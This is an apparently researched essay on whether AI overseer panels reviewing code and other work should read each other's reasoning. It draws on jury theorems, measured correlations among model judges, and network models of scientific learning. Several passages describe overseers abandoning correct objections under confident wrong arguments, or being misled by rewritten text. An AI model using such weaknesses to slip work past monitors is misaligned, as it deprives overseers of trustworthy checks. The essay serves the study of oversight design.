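# Should AI overseers be kept from reading each other's reasoning?

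## The question and the argument for keeping overseers apart

AI oversight means checking an AI system's work or conduct, whether the checking is done by people, other AI systems, or both. An AI system that does the checking is an overseer, and several overseers that assess the same item form a panel. Whoever designs a panel has to decide whether its members may read one another's reasoning before they give a verdict. Sharing reasoning can spread a good observation to the whole panel, but it can also spread one member's mistake and remove the disagreement that would have prompted a human to look closer.

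Suppose an AI coding agent submits a change that speeds up a company's login service by storing the result of each permission check for an hour. When an administrator revokes someone's access, nothing clears the stored result, so a dismissed employee can keep logging in until the hour is up. Three overseers review the change. Two read the code and its tests, find no problems and approve. The third traces what happens when access is revoked, notices that the stored result remains, and objects, though it is not certain because code in another file might clear the result.

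If the three report separately, the engineer in charge receives two approvals and one objection. A majority vote would let the fault through, but the engineer can see the split, open the file and settle the matter in a few minutes.

If the overseers read one another's reasoning first, the two that approved may check the lines cited in the objection and change their verdicts, correcting the majority's mistake. But the objecting overseer may instead drop a weakly held doubt after reading two confident approvals, one with the claim that another part of the service handles revocation. The engineer then receives three approvals and has no reason to investigate.

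An experiment has produced something very close to the bad outcome. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one overseer review a code change and a second, the critic, challenge the review until the two agreed. In one case, the first overseer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The first overseer replied with a confident general argument that cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. A rival design called MARS caught it. In MARS, three overseers write their reviews in parallel and a fourth agent combines them.

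That is one case, but the averages over 100 code changes leaned the same way. The interacting pair scored 0.457, MARS 0.501 and a lone overseer 0.495 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a review matches human developers' comments. When Qiu and Gill rewrote the pair's instructions to require that disputes be grounded in the code, its score rose to 0.533, the highest in the group. The original pair had already beaten MARS on a separate set of programming problems, solving 87% against 82%.

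### Why panels exist, and two that do

AI oversight is most routine in software, because AI now writes code faster than people can review it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) documents the resulting strain through 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company. Many organisations have handed part of the checking to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The AI company Anthropic has a team of agents review nearly every code change its own engineers make. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the agents search for bugs in parallel, filter out false alarms and rank the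 rest, and a human still decides whether to approve the change. The agents once flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

The wider research programme is called amplified or scalable oversight. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe its aim as using AI to extend people's ability to oversee systems whose work they can no longer easily verify. One mechanism they favour combines the judgements of human and AI raters who work separately, so the question of whether to keep overseers apart also arises when some of the overseers are human.

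A single overseer misses a lot. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave overseers 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had since confirmed. The best overseer named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time. A second overseer might catch some of the remaining bugs if it doesn't miss the same ones. In this hope, the field has moved from single AI judges towards panels, some of which vote and some of which talk. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a literature review, traces this change.

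SE-Jury is a panel that votes. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, introduced it under the name SWE-Judge and took academic peer review as their model. One language model scores a piece of code under five different sets of instructions:

- score the code directly;
- reread that first score and the reasons for it, and adjust the score if the reasons fail;
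- compare the code with a solution known to be correct;
- write tests and judge whether the code would pass them;
- list what makes the known solution correct and check whether the code has those properties.

Ten examples that humans have already scored are used to pick the combination of instructions, or strategies, that works best for a given set of tasks. The final score is the average of the scores from the chosen strategies. Each strategy produces its score independently, except the rereading strategy, which starts from another strategy's score and reasons.

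*CodeVisionary* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of three judges who see each other's reasoning. One agent first gathers material by running the code, writing tests, taking screenshots and searching the web, and all three judges receive its reports. Each judge writes down a score and the reasons for it, which the system then shows to the other judges. The judges have up to four rounds to keep or change their scores, question one another, and agree or disagree. They stop early if they agree on a score, and the system averages the final scores.

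Wang and colleagues also tested the system without discussion, averaging several scores for each piece of code. The correlation with human experts' scores fell from 0.301 to 0.248, which favours discussion, at least for this task, though neither correlation is high. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, later ran both designs on the same underlying model and compared them with human raters. Neither consistently outperformed the single AI judges of earlier studies. CodeVisionary did far better at rating how concise a summary of Java code was (agreement of 0.53 against −0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while SE-Jury did slightly better at rating whether summaries of Python code covered the right content (0.57 against 0.53). The two designs differ in their instructions and the material their judges see, as well as in whether the judges confer, so these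 gaps cannot be attributed to conferring alone.

### What overseers share, and when

"Letting overseers read each other" can mean several different arrangements, because an overseer's written reasoning usually contains three things that a designer could pass on separately. The first is evidence, meaning observations that bear on the question and that a recipient can weigh afresh, such as "the revocation routine never touches the stored results". The second is the verdict, which is the bare conclusion or score. The third is the chain of steps that leads from the evidence to the verdict.

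In the login case, an overseer that receives the evidence can open the file and check, while one that is told only of two approvals can do no more than count them or trust them. Full reasoning includes both the evidence and a verdict, so it is the most informative thing to share and probably the hardest to read without being swayed.

Timing matters too. If overseers read one another before they commit to anything, nobody will ever know what each would have concluded alone. If they read afterwards, their first verdicts stay on record whatever happens next. Separation, in the sense that matters here, means that overseers cannot read one another's reasoning or verdicts before giving their own. It does not forbid common evidence, and it does not forbid discussion later on, in which overseers of equal standing read one another and may revise. CodeVisionary's judges are separated until they have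 given a first score, even though they all work from the same test results. (Debate is different again: there, AI systems argue for assigned sides before a judge who decides.)

*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes a panel for reviewing research papers that follows the same order. Its agents first comment independently, to reduce premature consensus and conformity, which means changing a verdict because of who or how many hold another view rather than because of their reasons. Each comment then goes to the five other agents, and the system discards it if at least three oppose it. In such a design, a correct objection that only one agent holds is protected in the first stage but can still be discarded in the second.

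Whether an overseer should read the reasoning of the model it oversees is a separate question, because a designer can show every overseer the full record of the model's work and still keep them from reading each other's reasoning. There are good reasons to show them the record. Yu cites a comparison in which an AI judge that followed a coding agent's work step by step disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output. There are also risks. Yang and colleagues found that some overseers trusted a misleading description of the code they were checking, and keeping overseers apart cannot protect a panel from a misleading description that all its members have read.

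### A verdict and a warning

People set up panels to get a correct verdict and to know when not to rely on it. Disagreement among the members serves the second purpose by showing a human which cases to examine.

An arrangement can help with one of these and hurt the other. In an invented example, three separated overseers review 100 faulty code changes. They all object to 50, split on 40 and all approve 10. Two of the three object in half of the splits, so a majority vote stops 70 of the faulty changes. If the overseers read each other's reasoning first, suppose they all object to 72, split on 8 and all approve 20. The panel's verdicts improve, because a majority vote now stops at least 72, but the number of faulty changes that reach the engineer without any objection doubles from 10 to 20. In this example, letting the overseers read each other's reasoning is safer if the engineer only follows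 the majority, but more dangerous if the engineer looks into every objection.

The figures leave out changes that have nothing wrong with them. Separated overseers may disagree about many of these, and disagreement is of little use as a warning if it happens constantly. Each disagreement also takes up the time of engineers who, as Murphy-Hill found, already struggle to keep up.

Whether a warning gets out also depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. SE-Jury and CodeVisionary both finish by averaging their scores, so scores of 4, 4 and 1 give the same result as three scores of 3. The disagreement that separation preserves is then lost unless someone looks at the individual scores. *The End of Code Review* (2026) instead recommends that several independent agents must all agree before a change goes through. Under that rule, one objection is enough to stop a faulty change, but the change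 goes through if the only objector is talked out of it.

Agreement among overseers also doesn't prove that they are right. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a security vulnerability that did not exist. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which of a panel's decisions a human should recheck, and some of the errors it finds are ones where the panel strongly agreed.

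### The argument in three premises

The case for separation rests on three claims, each of which evidence could overturn.

1. The disagreements that overseers have before they read one another carry information about faults. This would be false if faults were no more common among the items that split a separated panel than among the items it approved unanimously.
2. Reading one another removes disagreement even where it does not remove error. This would be false if overseers who had read each other came to agree only where they were right, and went on disagreeing about the items that some of them had wrong.
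3. What reading adds does not make up for that loss. This would be false if panels that read one another let fewer faults through in the end, for the same computing cost and the same amount of human attention, once people had acted on whatever warnings remained.

The claim about first disagreements depends on the overseers not all failing on the same cases. If their errors are strongly correlated, as they may be when one model fills every role, they will disagree little and separating them will have little value.

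Disagreement can be lost without conformity, because an overseer can also be persuaded by an argument that is detailed, relevant and wrong. The engineer loses the warning either way. A rise in agreement after reading isn't enough to show this harm, since agreement should also rise when a panel has found the truth. But agreement can also rise without bringing a panel closer to the truth. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer scoring instructions made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people, though those judges were responding to better instructions rather than to each other's reasoning.

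Most of the dispute is about whether the benefits of letting overseers read each other's reasoning outweigh the losses. Someone who favours open reading can accept that disagreement is informative and that reading destroys some of it, but still point to the version of the login case in which the cited lines convince the two approving overseers. The answer will depend on how often evidence decides such exchanges and on whether a human reviews the panel's decisions. Separation ends once every overseer has committed to a verdict, so the only benefits that count against it are those the panel could not get just as well by talking afterwards.

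## What independent judgements are worth, and how independent AI overseers are

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which gives conditions under which a panel judges better than its individual members. It applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of them right. Each voter must be right more often than a coin toss would be, and the voters must err independently, so that, given the true answer, one voter's mistake is no clue to whether another voter is mistaken too. If both conditions hold, a majority of equally good voters is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

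If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%). With nine voters the figure is about 90%. If overseers met Condorcet's conditions, a designer could make a very good panel from mediocre overseers.

Keeping voters apart does not guarantee that they err independently, though. Imagine nine overseers that review 100 code changes without any contact. Each overseer is right nine times in ten on the 75 plain changes, but only one time in ten on the 25 subtle ones. Each is therefore right 70% of the time, as in the example above. But the majority gets almost all the plain changes right and almost all the subtle ones wrong, so it scores 75% instead of 90%. Adding another hundred overseers of the same kind would leave it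 at 75%.

The disagreements on this invented panel are also useless for finding mistakes. At least one overseer dissents on 61% of the plain changes, where the majority is nearly always right, and on 61% of the subtle ones, where it is nearly always wrong. An engineer who reopened every split decision would find mistakes no more often than one who reopened the unanimous ones. So the first premise of the case for separation, that early disagreements carry information about faults, can be false even when the overseers are perfectly separated. Whether it is false of real panels has to be measured.

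### Counting effective votes

Write down each overseer's record as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every item it got wrong. The correlation between two such records, φ, is 0 if the two overseers err together only as often as chance would have it, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For k overseers whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

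k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging k independent votes divides their random variation by k. When the votes share part of their error, that part does not average out, so the variation is divided by the smaller factor that the formula gives. As k grows, this factor approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. The invented panel has a φ of 0.57, so its nine members are worth 1.6 independent votes.

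Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main task, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and answered in one word whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common label from 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.56. Five of the nine judges amounted to 1.96 votes on average, so the other four added only about 0.22.

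Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items and simulated how a majority of the same judges would have done if they had kept their individual weaknesses but made their errors independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
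| Which of two explanations fits (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two AI answers is better (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task the panel beat its best member by 0.2 points, which is within the noise, and on the other three it did worse than its best member. That comparison slightly understates the value of a panel, because nobody knows which judge is best without already having the answers. The average judge scored 67.5% on the first task, so a designer who would otherwise have picked a judge at random gained 4.5 points on average by using the panel. The best stable method of weighting the votes closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges on one task, and less on the others.

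These judges each answered the same questions without communicating, yet all nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main task. Independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one item. A designer can keep judges from reading each other's reasoning, but that doesn't ensure that their errors are independent, and these judges lacked much of that independence even without any contact.

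### What a split vote was worth

Kohli's data also allow a direct test of the first premise. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items of the main task, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. On the 681 items where at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. When the vote was eight to one, the majority was wrong on 21% of items, more than twice the rate for unanimous verdicts. At five to four, it was wrong slightly more often than right.

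The premise holds here by a wide margin, since 251 of the 280 items that the majority got wrong had at least one dissenting vote. But rechecking every split vote would have meant rechecking two thirds of all items. Rechecking only the closer votes would take less work but miss more errors. The unanimous verdicts are also a concern. Condorcet's arithmetic, taken at face value, implies that about one in 5,000 of them would be wrong, but the actual rate was one in eleven.

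### Was the truth true?

Some of the measured correlation must come from how the answers were marked. On the first three tasks, the "correct" answer was the most common one among 100 annotators, and Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most. If the most common answer is wrong or arbitrary, nine good judges who all reject it will be recorded as making the same error. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge "failed", no answer had the support of even half of the annotators. Across all 51, about 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

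How much? On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to 2.67 votes, which is better than 2.18 and still very far from nine. RewardBench has fixed answers that don't depend on polling a crowd about each item, and the judges did worst there, at 1.99 votes, even though they were right far more often. (All nine also leaned towards whichever answer came first, which is a good example of an error that models can share without talking.)

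Kohli also applied the formula to people. Ten human labels drawn at random from each item's hundred were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the task. These labels can be correlated only through the items, so ambiguous items alone seem to remove about half of a panel's votes. The models lost many more, and difficulty as people experience it doesn't explain the gap. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.06. But items that are easy for people may be hard for every model, like the subtle changes in the invented example, and a measure based on human disagreement wouldn't detect them.

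The objection casts doubt on the exact figure but not on the main finding. A better reason for caution is that the questions were all short and had only two or three possible answers. An overseer reading a long code change can make many more kinds of mistakes, and two overseers might well make different ones. Kohli names code review as a case where the correlation may differ.

### Why models err alike

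Using models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors in Kohli's panel. Two models from the same developer had errors only slightly more correlated than two from different developers. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Picking the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 independent votes, because the better models tended to fail on the same hard items.

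A much larger comparison points the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, all to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random picking would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, human or machine. But that can't explain why some pairs of models agreed so much more than others. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an underlying architecture. It also rose with the models' accuracy, even when they had different developers and architectures.

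Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, then divides the remainder by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Across 130 models, the score rose with capability, even between models from different developers. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued. If it has, today's overseers miss fewer faults than earlier ones did, but the faults one misses are more likely to be missed by the others too.

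Shared errors also matter between an overseer and the model it oversees. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others and found that each marker gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%). A panel of models closely related to the one under review might unanimously approve its mistakes even if the panel members had no contact with each other.

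When Kohli had the judges reason step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated (0.456), the panel's effective size fell to 1.94 votes, and its accuracy fell to 69.2%. Rewording the question or adding randomness to the answers had almost no effect. Kohli attributes the increased correlation to the models reasoning along the same lines and so making the same mistakes. This is a single result on a single task, but it suggests that an overseer's written reasoning may be less of an independent check on another's than its length and detail make it seem.

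### Longer judgements: reviews of research papers

Reviewing scientific papers is closer to what overseers do than giving one-word answers is. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They had AI agents review 60 of the papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were in content and wording, on a scale where 1 means identical. The AI reviews were more alike, scoring 0.882 compared with 0.811 for the human reviews, and the difference grew when they compared only the weaknesses and questions the reviewers raised.

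Similar reviews don't necessarily reflect shared errors, since two reviewers who both spot a real flaw will write similar reviews. The scores are more informative. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, so the AI reviewers mostly agreed on things the human reviewers didn't see. On 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review, the human scores also predicted acceptance better than the AI scores did. That isn't a clean test of who was right, because the committee that decided could see the reviews, and most of these papers probably had more human scores to average.

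The best evidence of a shared error comes from another experiment by Baumann and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Separating the reviewers would not prevent this error, because each can be misled by the same rewriting when it reads alone.

### When voters are worse than chance

Condorcet's other condition, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, gets less attention, probably because it sounds easy to meet. When voters are more likely to be wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If independent voters are each right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is right only 27% of the time.

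For some kinds of oversight, it isn't clear that current models meet the condition. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model had to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The models ranged from about 41% to 60%, and only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored distinguishably above chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the 41% doesn't show that any model was truly worse than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

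A model can score below 50% by consistently using a wrong criterion, and Baig and colleagues found a possible example. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Nine overseers with this habit would outvote a tenth that judged the proposals on their merits.

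The human preferences used as the benchmark are also somewhat unreliable. They all came from ten researchers, who scored the proposals alone, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses only clear preferences in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, the strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time, but preferences as a whole matched only 49% of the time. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by showing which opinions deserved confidence. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had given a considered opinion, because the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had used little computation and no web search.

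Competence also varies greatly between tasks. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models planned a series of experiments on a fixed research problem while another AI system carried them out. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. The models could use the outcome of each experiment to check whether they were on the right track, but a judge of proposals gets no such feedback. Designers therefore have to test overseers' competence on the panel's actual task before deciding how many to use or what they may read.

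### Is there enough independence to protect?

These results could be used to argue for or against separation. If nine overseers that have never read each other's reasoning are worth only two independent votes, keeping them separate protects at most one vote, and it prevents them from learning from one another. But one could just as easily argue that this vote is worth protecting, because without it the panel would be worth no more than a single overseer.

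If two overseers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli found, this rises to 4.6% (0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is still less than half of what a lone overseer would miss. If the two then read each other's reasoning and always ended up agreeing, without becoming more accurate, the share of faults that passed without an objection would rise to 10%.

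The second conclusion fits Kohli's data better when a panel's dissents reach a human, because the little independence that remained was enough to put a dissenting vote on nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes. If the majority verdict takes effect without review, the first conclusion is closer to the truth. The vote of nine judges was hardly better than that of the best one, so losing the remaining independence would make little difference.

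Keeping overseers apart can only preserve the independence they start with, which depends on which overseers are chosen. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, was worth 1.72 independent votes, slightly more than the average group of three. Kohli could identify that pair only because the right answers were already known, so a designer who wants a similar pair has to test candidates on past cases whose faults have since been found.

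## How shared results can end an inquiry too early

The nine judges in Kohli's experiment simply answered the questions they were given. An overseer with tools also chooses which file to open or which test to run, partly based on what it already believes. Reading another overseer's findings can therefore change where it looks next as well as what it concludes. Economists and philosophers have studied groups in this position since the 1990s, using examples such as farmers, doctors and scientists. They found that such a group can settle on a wrong answer even when its members share honest evidence and weigh it correctly, and that sharing less sometimes makes this less likely.

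### The old treatment and the new one

Most of this work builds on a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. Their *Learning from Neighbors* (1996) studies how people choose between options when they learn from their own results and their neighbours', as farmers do when a new crop appears. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

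Suppose several doctors treat the same disease. The old treatment cures half of their patients, and they all know it. A new treatment cures either slightly more than half or slightly less, and nobody knows which. Each doctor has a belief about this, which is a probability between 0 and 1 that the new treatment is the better one. Every round then has three steps:

1. Each doctor gives that round's patients whichever treatment seems better, which means the new one if the doctor's belief is above 0.5.
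2. Each doctor counts the cures and also sees the counts of certain colleagues. Who sees whom never changes.
3. Each doctor revises the belief by Bayes's rule.

Bayes's rule is easiest to follow in odds. A belief of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. To take account of a result, a doctor multiplies the odds by

(probability of the result if the new treatment is better) / (probability of the result if it is worse)

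Suppose the new treatment cures 60% of patients if it is better and 40% if it is worse. One cure multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and one failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The old treatment cures 50% of patients in either case, so a result from it multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5, or 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Doctors who use the old treatment learn nothing about the new one. If every doctor's belief drops below 0.5, nobody uses the new treatment, so no more evidence about it appears and the group never discovers its mistake. This is called premature convergence, because the group agrees before gathering the evidence that could have settled the question.

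Bala and Goyal made two simplifying assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. The doctors never try a treatment they think is worse just to learn about it, and they draw conclusions from a colleague's results but not from the colleague's choice of treatment. Otherwise, they report honestly, give each result its proper weight, and never defer to a majority, so if sharing does harm in this model, conformity can't be the cause.

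### Four researchers and two unlucky results

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A to D, who initially assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one, which it is. C and D therefore test the new treatment, while A and B stay with the old one. By bad luck, both tests count slightly against the new treatment. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the two results multiply everyone's odds that it is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9.

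| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.299 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.316 | 0.410 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.463 | 0.564 |

D's odds start at 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, and the two results bring them down to 0.86, which is a belief of 0.463. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, and they will never return to the better one. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this is no freak accident. Had D not known about C's result, D's belief would have been 0.264/0.468, or 0.564, and D would have run another test. (Zollman's preprint has 0.5621, a small slip in the arithmetic.)

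D's next test might go badly too, so it isn't obvious how much the group would gain. Suppose every later test is like these, with a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment and a 40% chance of counting against it. By a standard result about random walks, a researcher who gives up once bad results outnumber good ones by k will eventually do so with probability (0.4/0.6)ᵏ. D gives up when bad results lead by two, so D working alone has a 4/9, or 44%, chance of eventually abandoning the better treatment. The group that shares everything has the same 44% chance, because it keeps testing as long as D does. C gives up when bad results lead by one, and so has a 67% chance of abandoning the treatment alone. But if C and D work apart, all testing stops only if both give up, which has a probability of 0.44 × 0.67, or about 30%.

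Separation helps because the two researchers' attempts don't depend on the same run of luck, much as two overseers with independent errors rarely miss the same fault. It doesn't improve their individual judgment, since D is no more reliable alone than in the group and C is much less reliable. But if the isolation is complete and C carries on and finds that the new treatment works, the other three never hear of it. Results have to be shared eventually, and the structure of the group determines how fast they spread.

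### Who sees whom

Bala and Goyal showed that a few widely watched people can mislead a whole population. They imagined an endless row of people, each of whom sees the results of the neighbour on either side. Everyone mildly favours a new option at first, so infinitely many people try it in the first round. If it is the better option, this population is certain to settle on it. Bala and Goyal then added a "royal family" of five people whom everyone can see. If all five have bad luck in the first round, each person sees five bad results and at most three good ones (their own and their two neighbours'), and everyone gives up the new option at once. If the new option is better but still fails 40% of the time, the chance of this is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, however many others succeeded with it.

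Zollman used computer simulations to test whether small groups have the same problem, and compared three kinds of network. In a cycle, the simulated researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds one member who sees everyone's results and whose results everyone sees. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The researchers started each run with random beliefs about a new treatment, which was in fact better than the old one. A run ended when they had all gone back to the old treatment or were all more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better.

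In 10,000 runs for each network at each size, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. Giving everyone the same full view made the group less reliable than the wheel did, so the wheel's central figure was not the main problem. In later reruns with ten researchers, the cycle succeeded about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%. But when a complete network did find the better treatment, it did so much sooner.

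Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six researchers 10,000 times each. Among the six-member networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and groups with fewer links were more reliable. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were each missing no more than three of the possible links.

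A comparison of the complete six-member network with the most reliable one shows why. After disappointing results, about four times as many members switched treatment in the complete network. When only one member was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. In a sparse network, an unlucky run of results reaches only some members at first, and someone who hasn't heard about it carries on testing. Good results also spread slowly, which is why these groups take so long to agree.

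All of these runs assumed that the new treatment was better. If the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and a sparse network only takes longer. For a panel of overseers, the equivalent of the new treatment would be a suspicion worth investigating. Fewer links between overseers would help the panel keep pursuing a sound suspicion after a first check happened to find nothing, but the panel would also spend longer on groundless ones.

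### The ulcer case and the value of temporary disagreement

Zollman later illustrated the danger with the history of stomach ulcers, which *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) retells. In the early twentieth century, some researchers blamed ulcers on stomach acid and others on bacteria. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer studied tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly, but the result stood until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned it, work for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

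Researchers had good reason to trust a large and careful study. Zollman suggests that if fewer of them had read it, some would have kept looking for bacteria and found the error sooner. That is plausible but impossible to check, and the history doesn't fully match the model. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but could not get his results published. In the model, his neighbours would have received those results and given them full weight. Part of the actual delay came from a failure to share and believe new evidence, which fewer links between researchers would not have fixed.

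Stubborn opinions, like limits on communication, can keep a question open. In a later version of the model, Zollman varied how stubbornly researchers held their first opinions. Suppose two researchers both expect the new treatment to cure 51% of patients and the old one to cure 50%. The first gives this opinion as much weight as results from 4 earlier patients, and the second as much as results from 6,000. Both then see 480 cures among 1,000 new patients. The first researcher's estimate for the new treatment drops to 48.0%, below the 50% expected from the old one, so the first stops testing it. The second's estimate drops only to 50.6%, so the second keeps testing it.

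Groups of very stubborn researchers did best in a complete network, because nobody gave up on an option early and the group could make use of the extra information. In a sparse network they did badly, because many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community benefits from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. A sparse network or stubborn researchers can provide this diversity, but combining the two can make the disagreement permanent.

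### Only when the question is hard

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the cycle would beat the complete network whatever numbers the model used. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of numbers and found that the cycle's advantage usually disappeared.

The original simulations had compared treatments that were almost equally good, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. Rosenstock and colleagues kept ten researchers and 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, but made the new treatment better. At a success rate of 0.51, the cycle's advantage was less than 2 percentage points, and from 0.525 there was none. (It never reversed, so a difference too small to detect may remain.)

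If the new treatment has a success rate of 0.501, a batch of 1,000 trials will show fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, so almost half of all batches are misleading. At 0.51 the figure is about 25%, and at 0.525 about 5%. When misleading results are that rare, there is little to gain from limiting their spread.

The size of the group also matters. With a success rate of 0.501, 100 researchers found the better treatment in 100% of runs when connected in a cycle and in 99.12% when connected in a complete network. The cycle therefore avoided about nine failures in every thousand runs, but it took almost a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20. Separation helps more when researchers run fewer trials per round before they reconsider, because short runs of bad luck are common.

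Separation therefore improves results in this model only if the group is small, each round brings little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to advise people to share less data exactly when data are scarce. They prefer remedies that let everyone see everything. Researchers could be more stubborn or more willing to explore, or the group could set a standard for how much evidence it needs before it drops a theory.

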